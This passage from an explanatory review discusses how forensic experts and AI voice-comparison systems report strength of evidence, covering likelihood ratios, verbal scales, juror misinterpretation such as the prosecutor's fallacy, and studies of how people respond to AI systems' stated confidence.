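The second sentence makes clear that the expert compared the probability of the same evidence under two hypotheses. The first gives a degree of support without explaining what support means, and a reader could easily take "strong support" to mean that the suspect is probably the speaker. Some scales make this worse by omitting the alternative. In the earlier example of the suspect with a brother, the ratio was 100 against an unrelated local man but only 2 against the brother, so "support for the suspect being the speaker" would leave out the comparison that matters most.

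The probability wording is logically better, but it is clumsier, and a hurried reader can still reverse it into "it is much more probable that the suspect is the speaker". Nobody seems to know whether it works better in practice. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand likelihood ratios and found that none had tested it.

### The case for words

Words are easy to read, and they suit a ratio that rests on judgement. If an analyst thinks that the evidence is some tens of times more probable under one hypothesis, writing "37" suggests a measurement that nobody made. The Forensic Science Regulator worries that jurors will see precision in a number that the expert didn't intend, so the guidance ties the format to the quality of the data:

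| Basis for the probabilities | How the expert reports the ratio |
|---|---|
| A large, relevant, good-quality data set | A number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more |
| Limited data that another expert can inspect | An order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", with a phrase |
| Experience alone | A phrase alone, with a warning that other experts may differ |

If the two probabilities in the ratio have different kinds of basis, the choice between words and numbers depends on the less precise one. The Regulator also rules out deriving a number from a phrase.

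ENFSI is stricter and requires even an expert who has only experience to go on to give the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis a number between 0 and 1, divide one by the other, and then look up the matching phrase. *Current state*, a 2026 review of how experts assess DNA evidence, describes the overall guidance on numbers and words as ambiguous. ENFSI's rule helps by making the expert consider both hypotheses before choosing a phrase, but it can't improve the judgement itself. In one study that Morrison and colleagues cite, handwriting examiners estimated how common particular features were and were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

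Switching to words would make such an error harder to notice without correcting it. Suppose 5% of people write a letter in a certain way, an examiner thinks that 25% do, and the suspect always does. The ratio should be 20, but the examiner gets 4. On the Regulator's scale, the examiner would then report "slightly more probable" instead of "more probable".

The case for words is weaker for an AI system than for a human expert, because a developer can easily test software on thousands of pairs of samples already known to match or not match. Without that testing, the system has no better basis for reporting "moderate support" than for reporting a likelihood ratio of 37.

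### The case for numbers

Every verbal scale gives different labels to almost equal ratios when they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. In the table, the suspect is one of 101 equally likely candidates before the voice comparison, so the prior odds are 1 to 100.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's phrase | Probability that the suspect is the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Moderate support | 49.7% |
| 101 | Moderately strong support | 50.2% |
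| 999 | Moderately strong support | 90.9% |
| 1,001 | Strong support | 90.9% |

Ratios of 99 and 101 should have practically the same effect on a decision, but they get different phrases. Ratios of 101 and 999 share a phrase, although the question is still open at 101 and nearly settled at 999. ENFSI acknowledges the problem, describing 999 and 1,001 as only trivially different. The Regulator asks experts to use their judgement near a boundary, so two experts with the same ratio may choose different phrases.

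If a system's output varies slightly from run to run, it can cross the boundary between two phrases by chance. Some DNA software varies in this way because it uses random sampling, so *Four model variants within a continuous forensic DNA mixture interpretation framework* ran each of four models five times on every sample and examined the effect on the phrase. An audio-language model that samples its answers could have the same problem. If the boundary is at 100 and the model's ratio is 95 on one run and 105 on the next, a reader who sees only the phrases may think that something has changed.

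Numbers can also be multiplied together, as in the earlier phone example, but phrases cannot. If two independent findings each give "moderate support", the phrases show only that the combined ratio is between 100 and 10,000. The Regulator's lowest category loses even more information, because it describes a ratio of 2.5 as no help in deciding between the hypotheses. Three independent findings with that ratio have a combined ratio of about 16, which the same scale would call "more probable".

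Reporting findings as numbers makes it tempting to multiply the numbers without checking that the findings are independent, and the result is valid only if they are. For example, two programs that analyse the same four seconds of speech do not provide independent evidence.

### Giving both, a range or an error rate

Where testing supports a number, the report should usually give both the number and a phrase, with the number first. SWGDAM allows a phrase only alongside the number. The phrase helps a reader who doesn't know whether 150 is a lot, and the number shows where the evidence falls within the phrase's category. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* calls phrases superfluous for anyone who understands the ratio. It suggests that a small table showing how the ratio would change different prior odds might be more useful, much like the two probabilities in the earlier sample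 report to the investigator.

A reader who sees only "10 to 100" cannot tell what kind of range it is, so the report has to explain what the range covers. Under the Regulator's guidance, an expert who writes "between ten and one hundred times more probable" is placing a rough judgement in a category. SWGDAM's ranges are statistical intervals, which show how much a calculated ratio might vary. Lund and Iyer's ranges show how the ratio changes under different assumptions.

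Experts also disagree about whether a ratio should have an interval at all. Xu and Vinci describe one side as treating the ratio as an estimate of a true but unknown value, which needs a margin of error. The other side holds that the ratio expresses the expert's own belief, so there is no true value to estimate. The first view is more useful for software, because calibrating the system on a different sample of speakers would produce a somewhat different ratio, and the reader should know how much it could vary.

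If a laboratory reports only one of several values, SWGDAM generally recommends the lowest. Its example is DNA evidence with likelihood ratios of 4, 1 and 0.1, depending on which population the analyst uses for comparison. Reporting only the 1 would look neutral but hide a result that favours the suspect by a factor of ten. The rule is deliberately cautious about incriminating evidence, which suits a trial, but all three values would be more useful to an investigator deciding where to look next.

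An error rate describes a whole set of answers rather than the answer in a particular case, though error rates are more familiar than likelihood ratios and some readers would prefer them. In the last section's invented example of clear recordings, scores averaged 70 for same-speaker pairs and 40 for different-speaker pairs. If the system reports a match whenever the score is above 60, it finds 84% of true matches and wrongly matches 2.3% of different-speaker pairs. The reported error rate would be 2.3% for both a score of 61, where the likelihood ratio is 6, and a score of 80, where it is about 1,800.

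Error rates from studies of human experts are broader still. The statistician Hal Stern said at a workshop summarised in *Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) that such studies measure error across a discipline and are less informative about the individual expert or the case at hand.

An error rate is still worth reporting next to the ratio, because it can include mistakes left out of the ratio's calculation. ENFSI notes that a DNA match probability does not account for laboratory errors that link the wrong person to a sample. If clerical mix-ups produce a false match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, a reported match cannot support a ratio much above 1,000, even if the software calculates a ratio of a million.

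### How people hear "likely"

Many AI answers use ordinary probability words instead of a forensic scale. "It is likely that this is the suspect" expresses a posterior probability, with the problems described earlier, and people also disagree about what "likely" means. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) starts from the finding that people interpret such phrases differently and often ignore guidelines that translate them into numbers. Its experiment with 924 people compared four ways of presenting the translations that US intelligence agencies use. One put the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A report that uses probability words should do the same, because a reader can easily miss a table in an appendix.

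Tone of voice can change how listeners interpret a spoken probability phrase. In *It is, uh, very likely?* (2024), 115 people listened to such phrases and gave the percentage they thought each one meant. When the speaker's voice rose at the end, as in a question, listeners' answers moved towards the middle, with lower percentages for phrases such as "very likely" and higher ones for phrases such as "unlikely". Answers varied widely between listeners, especially when the tone rose. Saying "uh" before the phrase had a smaller effect. Percentages for less extreme phrases, such as "probable", changed less.

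When an assistant answers aloud, its synthetic voice can add doubt or confidence that the system never calculated. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which listeners heard faster, lower-pitched speech with fewer pauses as more confident, and one study found the same effects for synthetic voices. If the software ends "very likely the same speaker" on a rising note, the listener may hear a weaker claim than the one on the screen.

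Stokes and colleagues also tested how speech affects decisions. Participants received forecasts of the night's lowest temperature as speech, text or charts and decided whether to salt the roads. The spoken forecasts earned the most trust but sometimes led to riskier decisions. A follow-up, *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), used six synthetic voices and 218 participants. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $3,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of a freeze was at least one in three. Speech again led to more risky decisions, even though the voices slowed down and paused around the uncertain parts. This time, however, listeners did not trust it more.

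The extra trust is therefore doubtful, but the riskier decisions appeared in both studies. Both of them gave weather forecasts to members of the public, and a detective listening to a voice comparison may behave differently. Showing the ratio and the scale on a screen or in a message as well would be a sensible precaution, since a listener cannot look back at a spoken number.

### When the model chooses the words

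The format can also change how often a model expresses doubt. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 450 short logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. In 300 of the puzzles, including this one, the facts did not settle the answer. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these 300 when it completed a sentence in words, for instance by writing "is" instead of "might be". The figure was 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

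The scoring does not explain the gap. Any score below 5 counted as uncertain, so the model gave the highest possible score in that 80% of cases. The 14% excludes 61 answers in which the model listed the options or repeated the facts. Counting all of them as wrong would raise the figure to 31%, still far below 80%.

A more serious difficulty is that the model gave its score without first stating an answer, so a 5 might have meant that it was sure, correctly, that the puzzle had no definite answer. However, when Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened 20 features inside the model that were associated with uncertainty, this corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences but only one of 241 overconfident scores. This suggests that the scores depended little on how uncertain the model was.

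The advantage of words also depended on the language. When the puzzles were in Italian, the model's sentences correctly expressed uncertainty only 44% of the time. These results come from one small model answering text puzzles without step-by-step reasoning, and Mazzaccara and colleagues cite evidence that larger models and reasoning reduce overconfidence. The results are a good reason to test each format separately, but they don't establish that a current frontier model would report its uncertainty more accurately in words than in numbers.

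Besides hedging at the right time, a system needs to use "probably" for a higher likelihood than "possibly", and to use each word consistently from one recording to the next. A limited search found no measurements of how consistently models use such words, but developers can measure this with the counting method described earlier for stated confidence.

Test data from human face examiners show how much evidence the phrase "strong support" can represent. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) reports the answers that 57 examiners gave on 20 pairs of photographs. Examiners chose "strong support" for a match in 158 of 684 answers (23%) when the pair showed the same person, and in 4 of 456 (0.9%) when it showed different people. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the phrase a likelihood ratio of about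 26. On ENFSI's scale, that ratio is "moderate support", and "strong" requires a ratio of at least 1,000.

Aggadi and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model and reached a similar conclusion, that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude. That may be too harsh, because the test's scale had no numbers, some of the tests they analysed used deliberately difficult images, and eight different-person pairs are too few to establish a ratio in the thousands even if that ratio were correct. But in tests where the phrases did have numerical ranges, typically about three-quarters of examiners chose a phrase that was stronger than the calculated ratio. A model trained on human writing may well have learned to overstate evidence in the same way, and counting how often its phrases are stronger than the calculated ratios would show whether it has.

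### What the standards bodies have settled

ISO's international standard *Forensic sciences* (2025), whose fourth part deals with interpretation, applies to every forensic discipline and to opinions based on statistical models as well as human judgement. Morrison and colleagues list it among the documents that recommend verbal expressions, either with numbers or instead of them. But it has not produced a common vocabulary. The Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, published seven months later, uses different terms in its verbal scale, although the Regulator describes the guidance as broadly compatible with the standard.

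In the United States, NIST is reviewing how forensic scientists in all disciplines communicate their findings. The workshop that Koch summarises was held in June 2024 to inform this review. Stern told the workshop that categories such as "identification" are easy to understand but convey uncertainty poorly, while likelihood ratios make the comparison explicit but are hard to understand. The project's web page, *Communicating Forensic Findings* (2025), describes the study as under way, with a public comment period to come. The page still listed no draft in June 2026.

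## How jurors interpret a stated strength of evidence

An expert can calculate a likelihood ratio correctly, report it in a sensible format and still leave jurors with the wrong idea of how strong the evidence is. Psychologists study this with mock jurors, who judge an invented case before and after they learn the forensic evidence. They usually change their judgments much less than the stated ratio requires, although part of the gap comes from how researchers measure it.

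### The effective likelihood ratio

To measure how much people change their minds, experimenters run Bayes' rule backwards. They ask a participant for the odds before the evidence and again afterwards, and divide:

effective likelihood ratio = posterior odds ÷ prior odds

Dividing a juror's odds after hearing the evidence by their odds before gives the effective likelihood ratio, which is the weight the juror actually gave the evidence. Suppose a juror in the doorbell case starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that the suspect is the speaker. An expert testifies that the voice evidence is 30 times more probable if the suspect is the speaker than if another local man is, and the juror moves to odds of 3 to 2 (60%). The effective likelihood ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.25, or 6. A juror who fully accepted the expert's ratio would have moved to odds of 7.5 to 1 (88%).

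Another juror starts at odds of 1 to 4 but commits the prosecutor's fallacy, taking the stated ratio of 30 as the odds that the suspect is the speaker. That juror ends at 30 to 1, so the effective ratio is 120, four times the stated one. If a juror starts at even odds, the fallacy and the correct calculation both give 30 to 1, so the experimenter can't tell which one the juror used.

### No clearly best format

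In their 2025 review, Morrison and colleagues looked for the format that lay people understand best. They found 17 papers in which people received numerical likelihood ratios. Many of these papers also tested verbal statements of support or random-match probabilities. A random-match probability is the chance that a randomly chosen person would match. For a simple DNA profile, a random-match probability of 1 in 1,000 is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Random-match probabilities don't work for voices, because one person's voice varies between recordings.

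People usually gave stronger evidence more weight than weaker evidence, whichever format they saw. But in all but one of the studies that compared effective ratios with stated ones, the average effective ratio was too low, usually by a very large factor. People given a stated ratio of one million often changed their odds by a factor of less than ten. They underweighted the evidence whether its strength was expressed in numbers, random-match probabilities or words.

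The possible exception is an experiment by Bayer and others (2016), in which adding a full verbal scale to the number brought the median effective ratio to the right order of magnitude. But participants answered on different scales before and after the evidence, and Morrison and colleagues could not work out how the experimenters had calculated effective ratios from the answers.

The formats differed more in the mistakes people made with them. Words led more people to treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Numbers seemed to lead more people into the prosecutor's fallacy, though that difference may have come from how researchers tested for the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best.

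### One step between low and high

Jurors may treat likelihood ratios as simply low or high. Morrison and colleagues suggest this after comparing results across studies, and they put the dividing line somewhere between 100 and 450. Their best evidence is an experiment by Ribeiro and others (2023), which tested five ratios. The table compares the responses with the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give a juror who started at odds of 1 to 100.

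| Stated ratio | Correct probability from odds of 1 to 100 | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | Lower level |
| 55 | 35% | Lower level |
| 550 | 85% | Higher level |
| 5,500 | 98% | Higher level |
| 550,000 | 99.98% | Higher level |

Some of the flatness at high ratios could be reasonable, because Ribeiro and others averaged probabilities, and a juror already at 98% can't go much higher. But this can't fully explain it, because participants in an earlier shoeprint experiment answered in odds, which have no upper limit, and a ratio of 495,000 still had no more effect than one of 450. The lower limit of 100 comes from several experiments in which people gave less weight to a ratio of 100 than to one of a million or more.

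The suggestion is plausible but untested. Most of the experiments used only two ratios, too few to distinguish a step from a gradual rise. One result counts against it. Koehler (1996) found no difference in response between ratios of 100 and 1,000, which should fall on either side of the step.

People can do better when they see two statements together, though a juror normally hears only one. In a 2018 experiment by Thompson and others, most participants could pick the stronger of two statements when one put the strength of the evidence in the hundreds of thousands and the other put it in the tens of millions. But 18% of those who compared random-match probabilities thought "1 in 100,000" was stronger than "1 in 10 million".

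A step would be a bigger problem for voice evidence than for DNA. DNA ratios can run into the millions, and differences between numbers that large seldom change a verdict. In the courtroom-listener experiment described earlier, the software's ratios for 15-second clips reached only about 750 for same-speaker pairs. Many of the differences such a system can detect would therefore fall below the step, and jurors might treat a ratio of 55 as if it were 5.

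### The weak-evidence effect

Jurors can become less confident of a defendant's guilt after hearing evidence that slightly favours it, as Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) found in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*. In their first experiment, 494 people read a summary of a larceny trial in which an expert compared the defendant's shoe with a mark. The expert gave a likelihood ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000, or used the matching phrase from a British verbal scale. People who read "4.5 times more likely" became slightly more confident of guilt. Those who read that the evidence offered "weak or limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis became, on average, less confident. In *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, which covers a talk by Martire, Perkins writes that more than half of the participants made this mistake.

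Jurors sometimes treat weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence, which is called the weak-evidence effect. Eldridge (2019), in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, compares the evidence to stones on a pair of scales, where a small stone on the prosecution's side can't tip the scales towards the defence. Martire and colleagues think that expectations explain the effect. If jurors expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, "weak" sounds like a failed attempt to prove guilt. They may reason that a guilty man's shoe would have matched the print better. That reasoning would be sound if the expert had ignored how well a guilty man's shoe should match, but a correct likelihood ratio already takes this into account.

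In the second experiment, with 411 people, weak evidence of innocence did not have the reverse effect. This fits the explanation if jurors expect less of the defence, which doesn't have to prove anything.

Morrison and colleagues describe a 2014 follow-up experiment that compared ways to prevent the effect. Of the participants who received only the phrase, 64% treated weak evidence for one hypothesis as evidence for the other. The share was 32% among those who also saw the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges, 13% among those who received only a number, and 38% among those who saw a cross on a line between the two hypotheses. Eldridge points out that the comparison with the line was not entirely fair, because the line had no numbers and its maximum was lower than the scale's.

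The figure for numbers may be close to the background rate, since some people in online experiments don't pay attention. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015), 6% to 8% of participants thought guilt less likely after hearing incriminating evidence, even though the researchers never described it as weak.

ENFSI's scale uses "weak support" for likelihood ratios from 2 to 10, so an AI report that follows it and omits the number could lead jurors to count a modest finding against the side it favours. Including the number is the best-supported way to prevent this. Eldridge also describes advice from Marquis and others to name the favoured hypothesis before saying how strongly the evidence supports it. For the doorbell case, such a report might read: "The recordings support the suspect being the speaker rather than another local man. This support is limited,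 as the evidence is about five times more probable if the suspect is the speaker than if another local man is." This order makes it hard to miss which hypothesis the evidence favours, but as of 2019 nobody had systematically tested it on jurors.

### Different weight for the same number

Jurors bring their own views about which kinds of forensic evidence they can trust. Thompson and Newman measured these views in 541 American adults, who read about a sexual assault. The victim could not identify the defendant, who had a seemingly credible alibi. Participants first learned that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty. They were then asked to suppose that the test had incriminated the defendant.

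Some participants were given DNA evidence from a bathroom tap, and others were given a shoeprint from a freshly waxed floor. The expert stated the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio of 100 or one million, as an equivalent random-match probability, or in words. Although the stated strengths were the same for both kinds of evidence, 24.1% of those given the DNA evidence convicted, compared with 9.9% of those given the shoeprint.

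The format mattered only for the shoeprint evidence. Stronger evidence led to more convictions when the expert gave a random-match probability, but not when the expert gave a likelihood ratio or a phrase. Thompson and Newman suspect that "one in a million pairs of shoes" sounded like the result of research on shoes, while "a million times more likely" sounded like an unsupported conclusion. If they are right, an expert who reports a likelihood ratio should also explain what data it came from.

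Voice evidence seems to face similar doubts. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020), 897 people read a judge's instructions and testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high for fingerprints as for voice. At that ratio, if half of a group convicted on the fingerprint, about one in eight would convict on the voice.

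A well-calibrated likelihood ratio of 100 means the same thing whether it comes from a voice or a fingerprint, because calibration already accounts for how often voice comparisons are misleading. A juror who discounts the ratio because "it's only a voice" counts that weakness twice. Jurors have good reason to doubt an untested voice comparison, and they can't know that the ratio already reflects this weakness unless someone explains how the developer tested the system.

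Error rates are one way to explain a stated strength of evidence, but research has not established whether jurors use them better than likelihood ratios. In four of the papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, some participants received both an error rate and a likelihood ratio, which made it hard to tell which one they were responding to. Morrison and colleagues recommend that experimenters present the log-likelihood-ratio cost and Tippett plots instead of error rates, because error rates suit yes-or-no decisions better than they suit graded ratios. However, jurors would probably need even more help to understand these alternatives.

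### Explaining the ratio to jurors

Nearly all of these experiments gave people a ratio without explaining it, which no competent expert would do in court. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested whether an explanation helps. Participants watched a video of an expert testifying about a voice comparison and giving a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. In some versions, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio means and how to use it to update the odds. The experimenters varied the other facts of the case to raise or lower the prior odds.

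Before and after the testimony, participants gave their odds that the suspect was the speaker. The table shows how many answers matched the correct calculation and how many matched the prosecutor's fallacy. It leaves out participants who started at even odds and ended at exactly the stated ratio, because their answers fit both.

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.74%) |
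| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

The explanation may have helped a few people update correctly, but only nine people did so in total, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The difference in the prosecutor's fallacy could also easily be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding.

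The test for correct updating was so strict that a participant who started at odds of 1 to 4, was given a ratio of 30, and moved to 7 to 1 would have failed, because the exact answer is 7.5 to 1. However, rounding alone does not explain most participants' answers. Their effective ratios tended to be higher when the stated ratio was 3,000 than when it was 30, but most were below the stated ratio.

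The explanation had two weaknesses. Its examples used a ratio of 4, so participants had to apply the method to a different number. Its first example also started from even odds, the one case in which the prosecutor's fallacy gives the right answer, so it may have taught some people the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues recommend using the ratio from the case and avoiding even odds. The earlier sample report to the investigator has the second problem, because it gives the probability for two equally likely candidates. An example with ten equally likely candidates would be better. With a ratio of 9, the probability that the suspect is the speaker would be 50%, whereas reading the ratio as the odds would give 90%.

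Charts that convert prior probabilities into posterior ones have not clearly helped either. When Nance and Morris (2002) gave people a ratio of 25, the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 without a chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with one. Morrison and colleagues suspect that listing probabilities obscured the simple multiplication, and they would list odds instead. One of their reviewers objected that most people know percentages better than odds. Nobody has tested which works better here. A chart may still help an investigator who only wants to look up an answer, but there is little reason to expect it to correct a jury's reasoning.

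### How common the prosecutor's fallacy is

Estimates of how many people commit the prosecutor's fallacy range from 2% to 93%, mostly because studies measure it in two different ways. Thompson and colleagues, like Nance and Morris, asked people for their own odds or probabilities and counted the answers that matched the fallacy. Thompson and Newman instead showed people fallacious statements and asked whether they interpreted the testimony correctly, and Bali and others (2021) did much the same.

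| Study | How it measured the fallacy | Random-match probability | Likelihood ratio | Verbal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris | Participants' own probabilities | 2% | 8% | not tested |
| Thompson and colleagues | Participants' own odds | not tested | 13–17% | not tested |
| Thompson and Newman | Agreement with a fallacious statement | 78% | 86% | 26% |
| Bali and others | Agreement with a fallacious statement | 74% | 93% | 84% |

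Agreement with a fallacious statement is a poor measure of misunderstanding because the statement can sound almost identical to the testimony. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, the expert said that the results were 100 times more likely if the DNA came from the defendant than if it came from a random person. One fallacious statement was that the DNA was 100 times more likely to have come from the defendant than from a random person. Many people may have agreed with it because they recognised the words. This would also explain why agreement was much lower among those who had received a phrase without numbers.

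The lower figures are probably closer to how jurors reason, but they include only people whose answers match the fallacy exactly and may miss others who were partly misled. If the true rate is about 15%, a jury of 12 would include about two people who commit the fallacy. Nobody knows whether the other ten would correct them, because all 17 papers in the review report answers from individuals, not from groups that discussed the case.

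Thompson and Newman found a link between fallacies and verdicts. Among people who accepted a version of the prosecutor's fallacy and no other error, 32% convicted, compared with 15% of those who accepted no fallacy. The rate was only 3% among those who accepted just the defence attorney's fallacy, which is the belief that a match has little value if other people would match too. The fallacies may have influenced the verdicts, but people already convinced of guilt may also have been more willing to agree with incriminating statements.

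Participants were unaware of these mistakes. They rated their understanding of the forensic evidence at 6.03 out of 7 on average, although nearly two-thirds had accepted at least one version of the prosecutor's fallacy. Asking jurors whether they understood a report is therefore a poor test of whether they did.

### Whether jurors really undervalue evidence

The effective ratios are low, but some of the experiments made high ones impossible. If people have to answer with a whole percentage between 1 and 99, the largest possible effective ratio is 9,801, for someone who moves from 1% to 99%. Someone who starts at 50% can't get above 99, so neither person's answers could match a stated ratio of one million. These limits matter because many researchers have concluded from the low ratios that jurors undervalue forensic evidence. Eldridge, for example, writes in a review that lay people "severely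 undervalue" likelihood ratios in both words and numbers.

Asking for odds removes the ceiling but may lead people to give small numbers. Thompson and Newman asked half of their participants to complete a sentence saying how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse. Most wrote a number with one or two digits, and the median effective ratio was 1.5. The other half used a 17-point scale from "impossible" to "certain", on which most steps changed the odds by about a factor of ten. Their average responses corresponded to ratios of about 10 for shoeprints and 100 for DNA.

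Thompson and Newman think the scale is more accurate because ticking a box is easier than thinking of a large number. But the 2025 review, which Thompson also co-wrote, suggests that people may choose a position on the scale with little regard for the numbers, and might choose the same position if the top of the scale were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million. This would be easy to test. Until somebody does, neither method establishes how much weight people gave the evidence, although both show that they gave DNA more weight than shoeprints.

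In seven of the 17 papers, researchers also asked participants about guilt, but the expert's ratio concerned only who or what left a trace. A juror can accept that the defendant's shoe made a print and still think the defendant had an innocent reason to be there. The effective ratio for guilt would then be lower than the stated ratio, even if the juror understood the stated ratio perfectly.

Jurors may also reasonably doubt the expert. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, the expert admitted under cross-examination that the stated figure covered only coincidental matches and left out laboratory errors and planted evidence. Thompson and Newman worked out how much weight the evidence deserves when all three are possible:

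likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [f + m(1 − f) + e(1 − m)(1 − f)]

Here f is the probability that someone framed an innocent defendant, m is the probability of a coincidental match, and e is the probability that the laboratory wrongly reports a match. Suppose a juror accepts that m is one in a million but thinks that f and e are each one in 1,000. The ratio is then about 500, so the juror is right not to use the figure of one million, despite having understood it.

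Thompson and Newman asked each participant to estimate the three probabilities and calculated the ratio those estimates implied. Participants who used the 17-point scale gave DNA close to the weight their own doubts justified, but gave shoeprints only about one-thirtieth of the weight they justified. Among those who answered in odds, the median effective ratio was 1.5, although their own estimates justified a median of 98. Doubt about the expert therefore explains the response to DNA fairly well if the scale is accurate, but it does not explain the response to shoeprints.

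For more modest ratios, only serious doubt would justify a large discount. Bali and others presented ratios of 100, and the median effective ratio was below 10 in every format. A juror would be justified in treating 100 as 10 only if they thought the method wrongly reports a match for about 9% of innocent people. That would be too pessimistic for competent DNA analysis, but it would not be absurd for a short, noisy voice recording if nobody had shown that the stated ratio already allowed for such errors.

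Thompson and colleagues found that participants with a higher opinion of the testimony gave it more weight, which fits the idea that people discount evidence partly because they distrust it. They also found that people with higher prior odds gave the evidence less weight, perhaps because they were reluctant to reach extreme conclusions. Such caution may be sensible in a criminal trial, but in these experiments it looks the same as misunderstanding the number.

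Most people give a forensic finding less weight than the expert states, and they distinguish poorly between large likelihood ratios. This doesn't establish that jurors undervalue evidence, because the experiments can't show how much of the effect is misunderstanding and how much is distrust of the expert's ratio. To separate the two, Morrison and colleagues propose asking jurors for their own posterior odds and for what the odds would be if they fully accepted the expert's ratio. A wrong second answer would show misunderstanding, while a correct one would show distrust if the juror's own odds were lower.

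An expert who expects jurors to undervalue the evidence should not inflate the ratio to compensate, because jurors who commit the prosecutor's fallacy may already be giving the evidence too much weight. The second juror in the worked example, for instance, had an effective ratio four times the stated one.

### Judges, and jurors who hear the recording

Professional decision makers may do better than jurors. *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges* describes two studies with Dutch judges. In the first, 39 judges responded similarly to a fictitious report that used likelihood ratios and to a conventional one. In the second, 79 judges understood such a report satisfactorily, both in their own opinion and on a test. Taroni and Aitken (1998), reviewed by Morrison and colleagues, showed people statements containing the prosecutor's fallacy.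 Criminal-justice professionals accepted them 15% of the time, compared with 32% for forensic-science students and 69% for forensic-medicine students. Training or experience probably helps, but 15% is still a high rate for people who decide cases.

Voice evidence raises a further difficulty because jurors may hear the recordings and form their own opinion. Hughes, Llamas and Kettig (2022), in *Eliciting and evaluating likelihood ratios for speaker recognition by human listeners*, asked lay people to compare 90 pairs of voices and give scores similar to likelihood ratios, which makes it possible to combine their judgements with a system's output. In December 2025, a journal accepted a later study by the same University of York team, *The effects of expert conclusions and additional forensic evidence on listener evaluations*, but a limited search found no published results.

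Jurors who add their own impression to the expert's ratio can easily count the same evidence twice, because both come from the same few seconds of speech and the ratio may already include everything they noticed.

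## How users and overseers respond to an AI system's stated confidence

A juror usually hears one expert make one statement about a recording, but an investigator, a radiologist or an alarm-centre operator may read dozens of AI reports a day and can often check an answer before acting on it. Recent experiments suggest that stated confidence helps such users when it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and when they have an independent way to check the answer.

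### Trust, discrimination and decisions

A confidence display can change how much people trust a system overall, how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and how good their final decisions are. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions about recordings and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The developer then adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer, and the user accepts only 70% of each. The user now accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but also accepts only 56 right answers instead of 72. The user trusts the system less but is no better at spotting its errors. The user has rejected 20 more answers, 16 of them right, so decisions will improve only if the user can answer those 20 questions with better than 80% accuracy.

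*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a study in which nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on spinal scans. When the physicians could see the system's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither result shows that they caught more of the system's errors, and the faster reviews may have been less careful.

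### Hedges on the right answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured all three outcomes using a visual puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks one from a set the person can't see. In the experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges, judged how confident the AI sounded, and said whether they would accept its move or question it. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

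The last column of the table combines the two acceptance rates. It counts accepting a right move or questioning a wrong one as a good decision.

| What participants received | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 86 | 43% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 | 56% |
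| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 | 67% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 | 54% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 | 68% |

Hedges worked about as well as seeing the board when Poelitz and colleagues used the answer key to place them, which no real system could do. When they placed the same hedges using the model's own uncertainty, the AI sounded just as unsure overall, but participants were much worse at telling right moves from wrong ones. Of the 42 moves with these hedges, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate for all moves. Acceptance of the 13 correct moves with hedges fell from 87% to 49%.

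The experiment clearly shows that these badly placed hedges were worse than well-placed ones, but the harm compared with the description with no hedges could be due to chance. Participants also stated what they would do in someone else's exchange, and might have acted differently in their own.

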